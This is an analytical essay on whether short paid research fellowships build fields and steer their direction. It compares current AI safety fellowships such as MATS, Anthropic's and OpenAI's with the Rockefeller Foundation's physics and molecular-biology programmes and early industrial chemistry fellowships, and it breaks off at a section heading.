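# Can short paid fellowships build a research field, and what do they do to its direction?

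## What a short paid fellowship is and how its effects can be judged

A research fellowship is a paid, time-limited place to do supervised research or training, with no promise of a job afterwards. Foundations, governments and companies have funded fellowships for more than a century, usually hoping to create or enlarge a field. A field here means a group of researchers who share questions, methods, places to publish and jobs to move between. The funder pays for the fellowship, and the host, which may be the same organisation, provides the workplace or the supervision. Each fellow has a mentor, a senior researcher who supervises the project and often picks both the project and the fellow.

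Fellowships overlap with degrees, research grants, internships and ordinary jobs. A degree ends in a credential whose standard a university sets, while a fellow usually leaves with a paper and a reference. A research grant normally goes to someone who already has a project, but a fellowship tends to supply the supervisor and the project, or at least a shortlist of projects. Interns are temporary employees who mostly work on their employer's products and systems. Employers create ordinary jobs because they need the work done. A fellowship's funder may well want the work too, but is also paying, at least officially, for what the fellow will do in later years, so the usual test of a fellowship is what happens to people after it ends.

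AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, people misuse it, or people lose the ability to correct it. Some researchers experiment on AI models, for instance by examining their internal workings or testing them for dangerous abilities, and others work on law and policy. Newcomers often enter the field through fellowships. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored programmes the most common route into a research role for people outside the field.

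### Three present programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 cohort runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April, and pays $6,400 a month. A separate computing budget, mostly for running and training AI models, provides up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. The summer 2027 cohort, from 1 June to 20 August, offers a total stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing, up from $15,000 and $12,000 in summer 2026. MATS moved to three cohorts a year with its autumn 2026 cohort, which lasted 10 weeks.

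According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants must be at least 18 when the programme starts, but they can come from any country or background and need no earlier work on AI safety. MATS helps with American visas but not British ones. It has no formal tie to the University of California at Berkeley, issues no student cards, and tells fellows to regard the stipend as a private grant to an individual. Formally, then, a MATS fellow looks more like a grant-holder than a student or an employee, although the daily routine is closer to the first year of a doctorate. Fellows commit 40 hours a week, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually also see a research manager on MATS's staff. They write a research plan midway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

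Some mentors work at companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. One or more mentors lead each "stream", a set of related projects under a shared agenda. Applicants rank the streams they want, mentors rank the applicants, and a matching process turns both rankings into a single offer.

Most MATS fellows stay for about nine to fifteen months, because they extend their fellowship after the first twelve weeks. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can extend for another 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month, and about 80% of those who apply for the extension get it. MATS said in its summer 2026 announcement that roughly 75% of all fellows continue.

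Anthropic is the sole funder of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and its staff mentor the fellows. It planned the pilot as six months of work from March 2025 for 10 to 15 people, particularly mid-career technical professionals. Later in 2025 it advertised fellowships of about two months, with a possible four-month extension. Fellowships now last four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The next cohort starts in January 2027, and each fellow will get about $15,000 of computing a month.

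Anthropic's pay depends on the subject. It set a stipend of $3,850 a week for safety fellows starting in 2026 and offers $4,615 a week to the January 2027 cohort in economics and policy. The higher rate comes to about $80,000 over the four months and is nearly three times MATS's weekly rate, though MATS adds free housing. Applicants don't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or publications. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school advising its own students, named strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Applicants must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows.

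Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and work out the details with the mentor. Projects must fit the company's research priorities and should produce something public, usually a paper. The programme has also expanded beyond safety. Anthropic listed five workstreams in the posting for its autumn 2026 cohort, covering safety, security, the performance of machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. Possible reinforcement-learning projects included building training exercises to make the company's Claude models more capable in the fellow's own subject. The number of Anthropic fellows is therefore no longer an exact count of people entering AI safety.

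OpenAI (2026) announced the third and newest programme, its Safety Fellowship, in April as a pilot to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, a little under five months. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors; OpenAI referred applicants to the application form for the amounts. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a research centre that also runs the workspace there for Anthropic's fellows. OpenAI invited applicants from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy research and the study of how people use computers, and put research ability ahead of credentials. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) or a dataset.

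OpenAI gives these fellows credits to use its models through the public API, but no access to its internal systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that hours before the announcement, The New Yorker had reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its internal safety teams. The Next Web interprets the fellowship as directing outsiders to safety questions at a distance from the company, without rebuilding those teams.

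The word "fellowship" is not a reliable guide to which programmes are of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) describes a plan for 1,000 fellows to spend a year working full-time for American nonprofits. A partner organisation will be their legal employer, and the work is not research. The post in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* lasts four months, like the main programme, but it is for people with a doctorate or similar experience in subjects such as philosophy and law. It pays $100,000 to $167,000 and gives access to internal evaluation tools. Fellows help to improve Claude in their own disciplines, which makes the post hard to tell from a short research job. The Anthropic Residency, for professors, founders and senior engineers, is not called a fellowship but has the mentors and fixed term of one, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

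### Numbers, direction and independence

People who ask whether fellowships build a field may be asking about their effect on its size, its direction or its independence. The effect on size is whether the field ends up with more researchers than it would otherwise have had. Direction means which questions and methods its researchers spend their time on. Independence is the field's ability to choose its questions and publish unwelcome findings without losing money, access or jobs. The three answers can differ for the same programme, which might add a hundred people who all work on whatever their funder already favoured, or add nobody but draw existing researchers to a neglected problem.

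Head-counts are the easiest of these to collect, and programmes publish them. Direction takes more work to measure, because somebody has to sort projects by subject. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) labelled each advertised project and mentor stream at four programmes, including MATS, with research themes. Such a tally shows what mentors offered, but it doesn't show what the fellows would have studied if left to themselves or what they went on to study.

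Independence is even harder to judge, partly because a researcher can depend on a funder for more than money. A MATS fellow receives a stipend from a nonprofit even when the mentor works at an AI company, while an Anthropic fellow relies on Anthropic for the stipend, computing and supervision.

Researchers also need models and data to study. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows have the API credits described above. Work done without inside access is easier for outsiders to repeat, and publishing it puts fewer company secrets at risk. But fellows cannot examine what only insiders see, such as a model still in training.

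Job prospects could leave fellows dependent on their sponsor even when a fellowship offers generous money and open access. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show a fellow to be a good fit, and it looks for people who would be interested in working there full-time. More than a third of past fellows have joined the company. A fellow hoping for an offer in four months has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the company, even if no one there would mind. This is only an argument about incentives, and it is weaker if the fellow has several plausible employers.

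### A worked example of counting

Suppose 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them later work in the field. (The career figures in this example are invented.) The programme could truthfully advertise a success rate of 80%. But to judge its effect, we need to know what would have happened to the same people and jobs without it (the counterfactual). If 60 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway, through a doctorate, a direct application or another fellowship, the programme moved 20 people into the field.

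Those 20 people took 20 jobs, and some of those jobs would not have stood empty. If half would have gone to equally good people, who now work elsewhere, the field gained only 10 researchers. Economists call this loss displacement: a fellow takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, so the field gains nobody. As a formula, with *N* fellows, a share *p* who end up in the field, a share *q* who would have got there anyway, and a displaced share *d*:

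gain = *N* × (*p* − *q*) × (1 − *d*) = 100 × (0.8 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 10

The programme can observe *N* and *p* but not *q* or *d*, and the field's estimated gain is very sensitive to both of the unobserved values. If 80 alumni work in the field and the displaced share is half, the field gains 20 researchers when 40 of the alumni would have entered anyway, but only two or three when 75 would have. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, and that figure alone is consistent with either result.

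The difference also affects the cost per researcher. The summer 2027 terms at MATS come to $43,200 per fellow in stipend and computing, before housing, travel and staff, or $4.32 million for 100 fellows. That is only $54,000 for each of the 80 alumni in the invented example, but $432,000 for each of the 10 researchers the field actually gained. The higher figure might be good value if the 10 are excellent, or poor value if a few more salaried posts would have attracted the same people.

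*q* might be high mostly because of selection effects, which are differences between fellows and others that come from who was chosen rather than from what the fellowship did. MATS applicants sit a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who get further on the experimental track face one or two standard assessments, with three to five hours of coding, and mentors may then add interviews and work tests. People who pass all this would probably have done well in many places. Anthropic wants fellows who would like to work there full-time, which is also a filter, so some of its later hiring reflects who applied. Low acceptance rates leave a lot of room for selection. Larkin cites estimates of 3% to 10% for the selective full-time programmes, and about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications for Anthropic's.

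The natural way to estimate a fellowship's effect is to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since the two groups should be much alike. Statisticians call the formal version regression discontinuity. It would be hard to apply to MATS, which makes offers by matching many mentors' separate rankings with the applicants' own, so no single score divides the accepted from the rejected. MATS also encourages rejected applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, so a group of near-misses from one round would include fellows from the next.

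Displacement depends on the job market. MATS describes AI safety as short of talent, and if employers really cannot fill their posts, *d* is close to zero because fellows who take those posts displace nobody. Acceptance rates of a few per cent show that there is no shortage of willing people, but not whether there is a shortage of able ones. Displaced people may also find other jobs in the field, in which case the field loses nothing, and a few fellows create jobs by founding organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research and a former fellow, says in a testimonial on the MATS announcement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is well placed to judge this, though he also has reason to be grateful to MATS.

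The formula leaves out some effects. The 60 who would have entered anyway may have entered a year or two sooner, or with better training, and a headcount some years later would not show either. Those who moved also left other work, perhaps in a field that needed them.

The same subtraction gives the number of fellows whose research direction the programme changed. If 50 of the 80 alumni go on to study their mentor's subject, but 35 of them had asked for that mentor because they already meant to study it, the programme redirected 15. MATS applicants choose the streams that interest them, so at least some of the match between fellows and mentors must exist before the programme starts.

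### How short is short

Among programmes that people call short, or compare with short ones, the longest last more than seventy times as long as the shortest. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to sitting American judges in two weeks, while young physicians in the Associate Training Program of the US National Institutes of Health spent two or three years in its laboratories. Evidence that three years in a laboratory changes a career is therefore weak support for a claim about a 12-week programme, and a null result from a two-week course is weak evidence about a year-long one. For the present-day AI programmes, the lengths of ARENA, ERA, LASR Labs and the MATS Residency come from Larkin, and the dates of the Washington fellowship come from GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Astra is Constellation's programme and pays $8,400 a month, plus up to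 $15,000 a month for computing.

| Programme | Length | Who takes part, and in what |
|---|---|---|
| Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges | 2 weeks | Sitting US judges, in an economics course |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | Engineers moving into AI safety, in a technical bootcamp |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Senior technical people, in mentored AI research |
| ERA:AI Fellowship | 10 weeks | People at any career stage, in safety and governance research |
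| MATS | 10 or 12 weeks | Mostly newcomers, with mentors from many organisations |
| GovAI DC Summer Fellowship | June to August | People from varied professions, in AI governance research |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Small teams, each taking a safety project to publication |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Newcomers to the field, with Anthropic mentors |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Outside researchers, with OpenAI mentors |
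| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | People moving into full-time AI safety work |
| MATS extension | 6 to 12 further months | MATS fellows whose mentors endorse them |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | Salaried researchers with their own agendas |
| NIH Associate Training Program | 2 to 3 years | Young physicians, in biomedical research |

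## Histories of fellowships in quantum physics and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid to train scientists in two fields that later flourished. From 1919 it financed the National Research Fellowships, which helped bring quantum theory to American universities. From 1933 to 1951 it ran a biology programme under Warren Weaver, a mathematician whom many writers credit with creating molecular biology. The National Research Fellows mostly chose their own topics, whereas Weaver picked a subject and then looked for scientists willing to work on it.

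Comparing the two programmes gives only a rough idea of what changes when the funder chooses the topic, because they also differed in decade, scientific field and how the Foundation paid out the money. Both supported people for much longer than 12 weeks. A National Research Fellowship lasted a year, with the chance of reappointment, and Weaver's typical grant ran for three years.

### Why the Foundation let others choose the fellows

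In 1919 the Foundation gave the National Research Council $500,000 to spend over five years, mainly on fellowships in physics and chemistry. The National Academy of Sciences had set up the Council in 1916 to organise American science for war. The Council's board had members from universities, industry and government, and the Council, not the Foundation's staff, selected the fellows.

The historian Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, traces this arrangement to the trustees' fear of seeming to control science. The Foundation was very rich and answered to no electorate, and its right to influence national institutions had been fiercely disputed before the First World War. In 1916 it turned down a request to support academic research. The trustees, whom Kohler describes as conservative men of affairs, disliked planning in principle and worried that grants to hand-picked individuals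 would look like "dictating the course of scientific research". Letting the Council's committees choose the fellows protected the Foundation from accusations of favouritism.

The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research* gives two further reasons. A brief venture into industrial relations had brought the Foundation bad publicity and made the trustees wary of running anything new themselves. They also doubted that they or their staff knew enough science to judge research proposals.

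The Council's terms gave fellows considerable freedom. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *National Research Fellowships in Physics and Chemistry* (1919), a fellow would ordinarily earn $1,500 in the first year and more on reappointment. Most applicants needed a doctorate or its equivalent. They drew up their own research plan and named the institution they thought best suited to it, and the board gave much weight to the judgement they showed in doing so. Fellows could spend up to a fifth of their time on teaching or advanced courses, but they could not take other paid work. They had to make all their results public, and the Council withheld the last salary payments until they had written up their research for publication. The board funded fellows' own plans, whereas Anthropic's fellows today choose among projects that its mentors propose.

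The Council chose 13 fellows in the first year, seven in chemistry and six in physics. The Foundation extended the scheme to medical science in 1922 and to biology in 1923, and then kept renewing it. The National Academies' *An Historical View*, a chapter on the history of postdoctoral training, counts 1,359 fellows between 1919 and 1949. The fellowships cost about $5 million in total, or some $3,700 each. American science was small at the time, and the share of new doctoral graduates in physics, chemistry, mathematics and zoology who won one of these fellowships in the 1920s and 1930s was of the same order as the share who took any postdoctoral post in 1967.

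Applicants could name any host with suitable facilities, and many chose the same few. Of the 1,146 fellows the Council chose up to 1938, 263 went abroad. Harvard received 218 for at least part of their fellowship, Princeton 117, Chicago 105 and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) 93. Rockefeller money had helped make several of these places attractive. The General Education Board, another Rockefeller charity, gave $2.5 million each to Caltech and Chicago and $2 million to Princeton to establish or improve their physics departments.

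The Foundation did not choose fellows' research questions, but it still had some influence over the direction of research. It decided which sciences were eligible, and its building grants helped determine which laboratories a sensible applicant would name.

### How quantum theory reached American universities

Physicists in Europe worked out quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and radiation behave on the scale of atoms, in the mid-1920s. American physics departments were then strong in experiment and weak in theory. In an essay for the American Physical Society that relies heavily on the historian Stanley Coben's work, Datta lists the obstacles: little money for theorists, a national preference for practical results, and distance from Europe. Americans usually read the German journals at least a month later than Germans or Danes did, a serious handicap while the theory was changing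 quickly. The physicist John Van Vleck recalled that very few people in the United States understood theoretical quantum physics in the early 1920s, but that young American theorists had joined the field by the end of the decade.

Fellowships gave new PhDs time for research when most would otherwise have gone straight into heavy teaching, and they paid for travel. The International Education Board, another Rockefeller charity, awarded its first fellowships in 1924 and brought 218 foreign fellows to American institutions in its first six years. The Guggenheim Foundation, which chose its first fellows in 1925, expected most of them to study in Europe.

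Linus Pauling had the kind of career that the funders hoped for. He took his doctorate at Caltech in 1925, held a National Research Fellowship, and then went to Europe on a Guggenheim Fellowship to learn quantum mechanics from the people developing it. He returned to a post at Caltech, used the theory to explain the chemical bond, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954. The Rockefeller Foundation kept supporting him, with a grant in 1930 and another in 1938 for work on the structure of haemoglobin, according to *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"*. By then he had become one of the main scientists in Weaver's programme.

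The effect of fellowships on J. Robert Oppenheimer's career is harder to judge. He took his doctorate in 1927 at Göttingen, where physicists had helped create quantum mechanics, and then held a National Research Fellowship at Harvard and Caltech. He returned to Europe on an International Education Board fellowship. In 1929 he took up posts at Berkeley and Caltech, where he trained many of the next generation of American theorists. He was already a quantum theorist before the fellowships, so they cannot have drawn him into the field. They may have made it easier for him to settle in American universities, particularly Caltech. He also came from a wealthy family and could probably have paid for the same travels himself.

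The Rockefeller Archive Center credits a group of fellows, including Pauling, Oppenheimer, Carl Eckart and William Houston, with turning Caltech from a small engineering school into a world centre of quantum physics. That is plausible, but Caltech was also changing for other reasons when they arrived. Robert Millikan, who ran it, arranged for at least one leading European theorist to visit every year.

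Edward Kemble began teaching quantum theory at Harvard in 1919, the year the Council chose its first fellows. Universities also gave permanent posts to more than a dozen European theorists. Michigan hired George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, and Princeton hired Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann. Some of the Europeans came because quotas on Jewish faculty or rigid hierarchies had blocked their careers at home. A returning fellow could join a theory group only if some department wanted one, and Datta gives much of the credit for that interest to a few determined department heads.

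The fellowships probably mattered, but the growth of American theoretical physics doesn't show how much, because the same departments were adding professors, courses and buildings in the same years.

The evidence on direction is a little clearer. The Foundation and the Council cannot have designed the 1919 scheme to spread quantum mechanics, because physicists had not yet invented it. Fellows wrote their own plans, so they could move to the new theory as soon as it appeared. A funder with firm views on topics might have held them back. Kohler reports that Weaver, then at the University of Wisconsin, thought quantum mechanics was a flash in the pan.

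Temporary funding may also have made young researchers less dependent on senior professors. *Knabenphysik*, the summary of a project at the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, describes the inventors of quantum mechanics as a network of about two hundred mostly young researchers from many countries. They lived precariously on fellowships and short appointments, but this gave some of them a certain independence from their professors. The summary links some of the theory's most radical ideas to that independence. This is an interpretation of one exceptional episode, and many people on short contracts have found that insecurity makes them more cautious.

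### What the fellows' success does and does not prove

The usual argument for the National Research Fellowships is the later success of their fellows. By 1950, 65 of them had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and three had won Nobel prizes. About 64% held teaching posts, ranging from 87% of the mathematicians to 46% of the chemists. Like MATS's count of alumni who work in AI safety, these figures don't show how many fellows would have succeeded without the fellowship. Many probably would have, since the board chose people who had already shown unusual ability in research.

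The National Academies chapter also cites a study of 500 scientists whom the directory *American Men of Science* newly marked as leaders in its 1937 and 1943 editions. More than half had held postdoctoral posts, mostly National Research Fellowships, and 85% said the experience had contributed much to their later achievement. But the study covered only people who had succeeded, so it did not include the views of fellows who left research or who stayed and did little.

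In 1950 Millikan called the fellowships "the most effective agency" in America's scientific development during his lifetime. He knew the scheme as well as anyone, but he had also negotiated the original grant for the Council and then led one of the universities that gained most from it.

The praise may be right, but a programme that just picked 1,359 promising people and paid them for a year would have left similar records.

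### How Weaver chose a subject

By the mid-1920s American universities had outgrown the Foundation's fixed endowment. In Kohler's account, the Foundation could no longer dominate academic science by paying for buildings, so it had to concentrate on something narrower to keep its influence. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer and trustee, reorganised the Rockefeller charities into a single foundation with five divisions, and the officer in charge of each gained real power over research policy.

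Kohler concludes that the natural sciences division's choice of field was largely a historical accident, and that a different director might have taken it in quite another direction. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who became director in 1930, proposed supporting the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. He resigned in August 1931, and the Foundation's president, the mathematical physicist Max Mason, turned to Weaver, a former colleague. Weaver had come to believe that the future of the physical sciences lay in applying them to living things, a view Mason and the trustees welcomed.

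Weaver's first plan, in autumn 1932, covered mathematics, the earth sciences and the structure of matter as well as biology. Mason cut almost everything except the physics and chemistry of "vital processes", the basic workings of organisms. A small programme in earth science survived until the trustees ended it in 1934. The Depression had reduced the Foundation's income, and many people blamed physics and chemistry for unemployment, so a plan to apply those sciences to human health and behaviour was easier to defend. Kohler argues that the lack of money helped Weaver by reducing his programme to one coherent theme.

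In its early years the programme relied less on fellowships and more on grants to established scientists. Between 1929 and 1932, before Weaver took over, the natural sciences division spent $1.86 million on the Council's fellowships and only $368,000 on research grants to individuals. Weaver developed fellowships in "vital processes", and he planned small grants of up to $1,000 to help former fellows in their first jobs. But committees of experts normally awarded fellowships, which left the Foundation's officers little control over them. In 1934 the trustees cut back fellowships outside the favoured subjects and abolished the general research grants that universities could spend as they liked.

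Weaver came to prefer the "project-grant", which averaged about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. It typically paid for a physicist or chemist and a biologist to apply a new physical technique to a biological problem. One early grant went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University for biological work with heavy water. Another let Niels Bohr and two colleagues in Copenhagen use radioactive isotopes to study physiology. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, of which 16 were in biochemistry and biophysics. He could look for suitable scientists himself, and he often discreetly shaped their projects.

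Much of the credit for the programme's effects therefore belongs to grants, which makes it weaker evidence about fellowships than popular accounts suggest. But fellowships did give scientists access to new instruments that existed in only a few places, as Rheinberger's *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (2012) helps to explain. Uppsala had the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at great speed, while Cambridge and Caltech were strong in using X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. The skill of running these machines stayed with the teams that built them, and the technology did not spread widely until the late 1950s. Until then, scientists had to travel to the instruments, and the Foundation's fellowships paid for young Europeans to spend a year in a leading American or European laboratory.

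Max Delbrück, a physicist from Berlin, came to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937. He began to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and the group that formed around him became one of the centres of molecular biology. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1969 with two other phage researchers, including Salvador Luria, a medical doctor from Turin who had held a Guggenheim Fellowship.

Delbrück was interested in biology before his Caltech fellowship. Kohler names him with Bohr among the physicists who were predicting a quantum revolution in biology by the early 1930s. The Rockefeller Foundation may have contributed to that interest unintentionally, since an earlier Rockefeller fellowship, which Delbrück held as a physicist, had taken him to Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The rise of the Nazis also played a part. Rheinberger lists Delbrück, Luria and several other founders of molecular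 biology as émigrés, some of whom had no choice about leaving. The Foundation helped many scientists who had fled to settle in new posts, but it had not caused them to move.

Weaver named the result in the Foundation's annual report for 1938, where he wrote of "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Warren Weaver*). Earlier names for the programme included "psychobiology" and "experimental biology".

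### Complaints from scientists in 1934

When Fosdick reviewed the Foundation's work in 1934, he asked a group of outside scientists about Weaver's programme, and several objected to the whole idea of planned research. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory, wanted less planning and more opportunism. The most determined critic was Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute, a separate research centre that left its department heads free to follow their own interests. In letters that Kohler quotes, Flexner argued that such a plan would shut out some areas of research and tempt scientists into others for the money. He also found it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have so much say over biology and medicine. If he had been a trustee, he wrote, he could have pointed to projects that seemed framed to fit the Foundation's scheme.

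Flexner had reason to dislike the programme, since he had built his career on the opposite policy, but Fosdick made much the same point in his report to the trustees. He wrote that institutions would "develop a zeal" for any subject in which a foundation announced an interest, and that a foundation could easily choose badly. His remedy was to ask the officers for caution and tact. The review left Weaver with more power than before, because most of the cuts the trustees ordered fell on general programmes outside his control.

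Flexner's argument applies to almost any funder that sets topics. Scientists gave up other work to qualify for grants, but nobody recorded that work, and it will never appear in a list of successful projects.

The clearest evidence that Weaver changed the direction of research comes from biochemistry. Kohler finds that few recipients of biochemistry grants were biochemists in the ordinary academic sense. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians or biologists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. By the late 1930s a younger generation of biochemists, many with Rockefeller support, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

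In 1936 Weaver told the trustees, more modestly, that a considerable part of the money had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature, and that the programme's real success was a smaller set of projects that would not otherwise have happened.

### Did the Foundation create molecular biology?

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view that the Rockefeller Foundation's policies of the 1930s were central to the rise of molecular biology in the 1960s. Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst each published a reply. García Deister (2011) describes the exchange in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, sides with Abir-Am and extends her argument.

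Abir-Am accepted that the Foundation was among the steadiest funders of the life sciences between 1930 and 1960, but she denied that this funding created a new discipline. In her view, the policy transferred techniques from physics and chemistry to biology through well-chosen scientists who were also good administrators. She called this a "colonisation" of biology by physics. She argued that the policy sped up the use of physical methods, but that the discipline depended on a later rearrangement of power and knowledge between the two sciences, to which the Foundation contributed less than it appeared to.

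Yoxen thought the Foundation spread techniques and also selected problems, experimental systems and methods. In his view, it changed what biologists would accept as an explanation by organising its support around problems framed in molecular terms. Fuerst similarly thought that physics supplied the new field's questions as well as its tools.

García Deister tests this with the operon model, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod published in 1961 at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. An operon is a group of neighbouring genes in a bacterium that switch on and off together. In the best-known case, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and keeps the genes off until the sugar lactose appears and disables it. Historians often present the model as the solution to one of the fundamental problems the Foundation had set out to solve.

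Jacob and Monod's work on gene regulation doesn't fit that story. In the institute's attic, Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while on the ground floor Monod was studying how bacteria begin to make an enzyme when they need it. Gene regulation became a recognised problem only when the two men noticed that their results looked like the same phenomenon. In 1945 Pauling had asked the Foundation for $6 million over 15 years to pursue the central problems of biology, and gene regulation was not among them. The Foundation did help Monod's laboratory in the mid-1950s, but by supplying apparatus.

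This is good evidence that the Foundation did not set molecular biology's questions in advance. But it is only one discovery, from a French laboratory at the end of the period, and it leaves open whether Rockefeller money had built up the people and tools that such discoveries depended on. In García Deister's account, researchers' constant movement between Paris and American laboratories in the 1940s and 1950s played a large part, and fellowships pay for that kind of movement.

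The two sides rely on different records. Kohler works from the Foundation's own papers, such as Weaver's progress reports, the trustees' agendas and the letters between officers. These are excellent evidence of what the Foundation intended and paid for, and reasonable evidence of who began to use which methods, but much weaker evidence of what biologists would have done without the money. Kohler himself notes that Weaver's idea was commonplace by 1932, and that reformers in genetics, embryology and the study of hormones were already calling for more physics and chemistry.

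Abir-Am's case depends more on dates and institutions. García Deister cites work by the historian Susan Wright showing that government money reduced private foundations to a minor role soon after the Second World War, well before molecular biology took shape as a discipline.

The historian Bruno Strasser dates molecular biology's social existence to about 1960, and much of Rheinberger's account supports this date. In the decades after the war, more and more researchers adopted the label "molecular biology" for themselves. European governments took up the subject around 1960, and institutes of molecular biology followed in all the major European countries. Delbrück played a leading part in Germany. The Rockefeller Archive Center, by contrast, says that scientists quickly adopted Weaver's term after 1938.

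Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a field. Weaver's scientists shared some methods by 1940 but had few jobs in common. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, an online post about an essay on Weaver, quotes the essay as saying that scientists who moved into the subject from physics or biochemistry in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble. Kohler's evidence supports the claim that the programme affected the direction of research by changing how biochemists and some other scientists worked. It does not show that the programme was necessary for the discipline of the 1960s to emerge, and Abir-Am's argument gives some reason to doubt that it was.

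### The subjects that came to nothing

Short accounts of Weaver's programme tend to leave this dispute out. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the Foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The online post goes further and says that Weaver "basically created the field". The Roundtable is an association of donors, who would like to think that well-placed gifts can create a field.

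Conclusions drawn from histories like these suffer from survivorship bias because they rest only on fields that lasted. A historian of molecular biology starts with an established field, looks for its early patrons, and finds the Rockefeller Foundation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders backed ten small subjects in the 1930s and three grew into fields, while three of ten other subjects grew just as well with no special backing. The histories of the three funded fields would all correctly describe a patron's early support, even though that support made no difference to the number of fields.

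Weaver's programme had its own failures, which its later name, "molecular biology", helps to hide. When he presented his plans to the trustees in the winter of 1933–34, he asked whether scientists could learn to breed superior people, bring sex under rational control, cure disorders of the glands and turn psychology into a tool for everyday use. David Edsall, a trustee and dean of the Harvard Medical School, doubted that large spending would bring quick results. By 1937 the Foundation had moved hormones, nutrition and sex research out of Weaver's division. Kohler thinks Weaver was rather relieved, because these subjects had gone out of fashion. The physical and chemical part went well, and in 1938 it gave the whole programme its name. Kohler does think, however, that one idea, reforming biology with the methods of physics, ran through the programme from the beginning.

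Individual projects show the same pattern. The division supported work on "mitogenic radiation", rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off, which most biologists later dismissed as an error. In 1936 Weaver listed the scientists who best showed the programme's deeper influence. The list included Pauling, who appears in every history, and Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician whose theory of protein structure Pauling and other chemists rejected within a few years.

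Biophysics is the closest example of a whole subject that was funded but did not, at least at the time, become a field. Weaver's division had funded projects in it since 1933, yet in 1938 he called it "an orphan subject". It had no core of shared problems, few recognised university departments and no outstanding investigators. Able young physicists hesitated to enter it, even if they were interested, because they saw no reasonable chance of a permanent job. Weaver thought building the field would take professorships, laboratories and a systematic effort to recruit and train people, and the Foundation was unwilling to take that on.

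Biophysics is an imperfect example, because the support went mostly to projects rather than fellows, and the field did acquire its own departments and societies after the war. But the contrast with quantum physics is useful because the same Foundation paid for both. National Research Fellows in physics finished their fellowships while American departments were competing to build theory groups, and 103 of the 196 physics fellows held teaching posts in 1950. Young physicists who trained in biophysics in the 1930s had no such departments to apply to. More fellowships would have trained more biophysicists, but would not have created the posts they needed to stay in the field.

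We know about even this case mainly because Weaver became famous and historians studied his papers. A funder whose subjects all failed would be much less likely to attract a historian. A better test would follow every subject on the Foundation's complete list of fellowships and grants between 1919 and 1951, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with similar subjects that the Foundation considered and turned down. The Foundation's archives record some of these rejected subjects, such as the agriculture and forestry programmes that Spoehr proposed before he resigned.

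## Fellowships paid for by companies in early American chemistry

In 1907, Robert Kennedy Duncan, a professor of industrial chemistry, started a fellowship scheme at the University of Kansas. American manufacturers paid the university to put a chemist to work on one of their problems, usually for a year or two, and could then offer that person a job. The fellows therefore knew of at least one possible employer, whereas young physicists who trained in biophysics in the 1930s had few jobs to move into. Duncan took the scheme to Pittsburgh, where it became the Mellon Institute of Industrial Research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also took money from companies in these years, while one of its chemists was trying to build up fundamental research there.

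### How Duncan's scheme began

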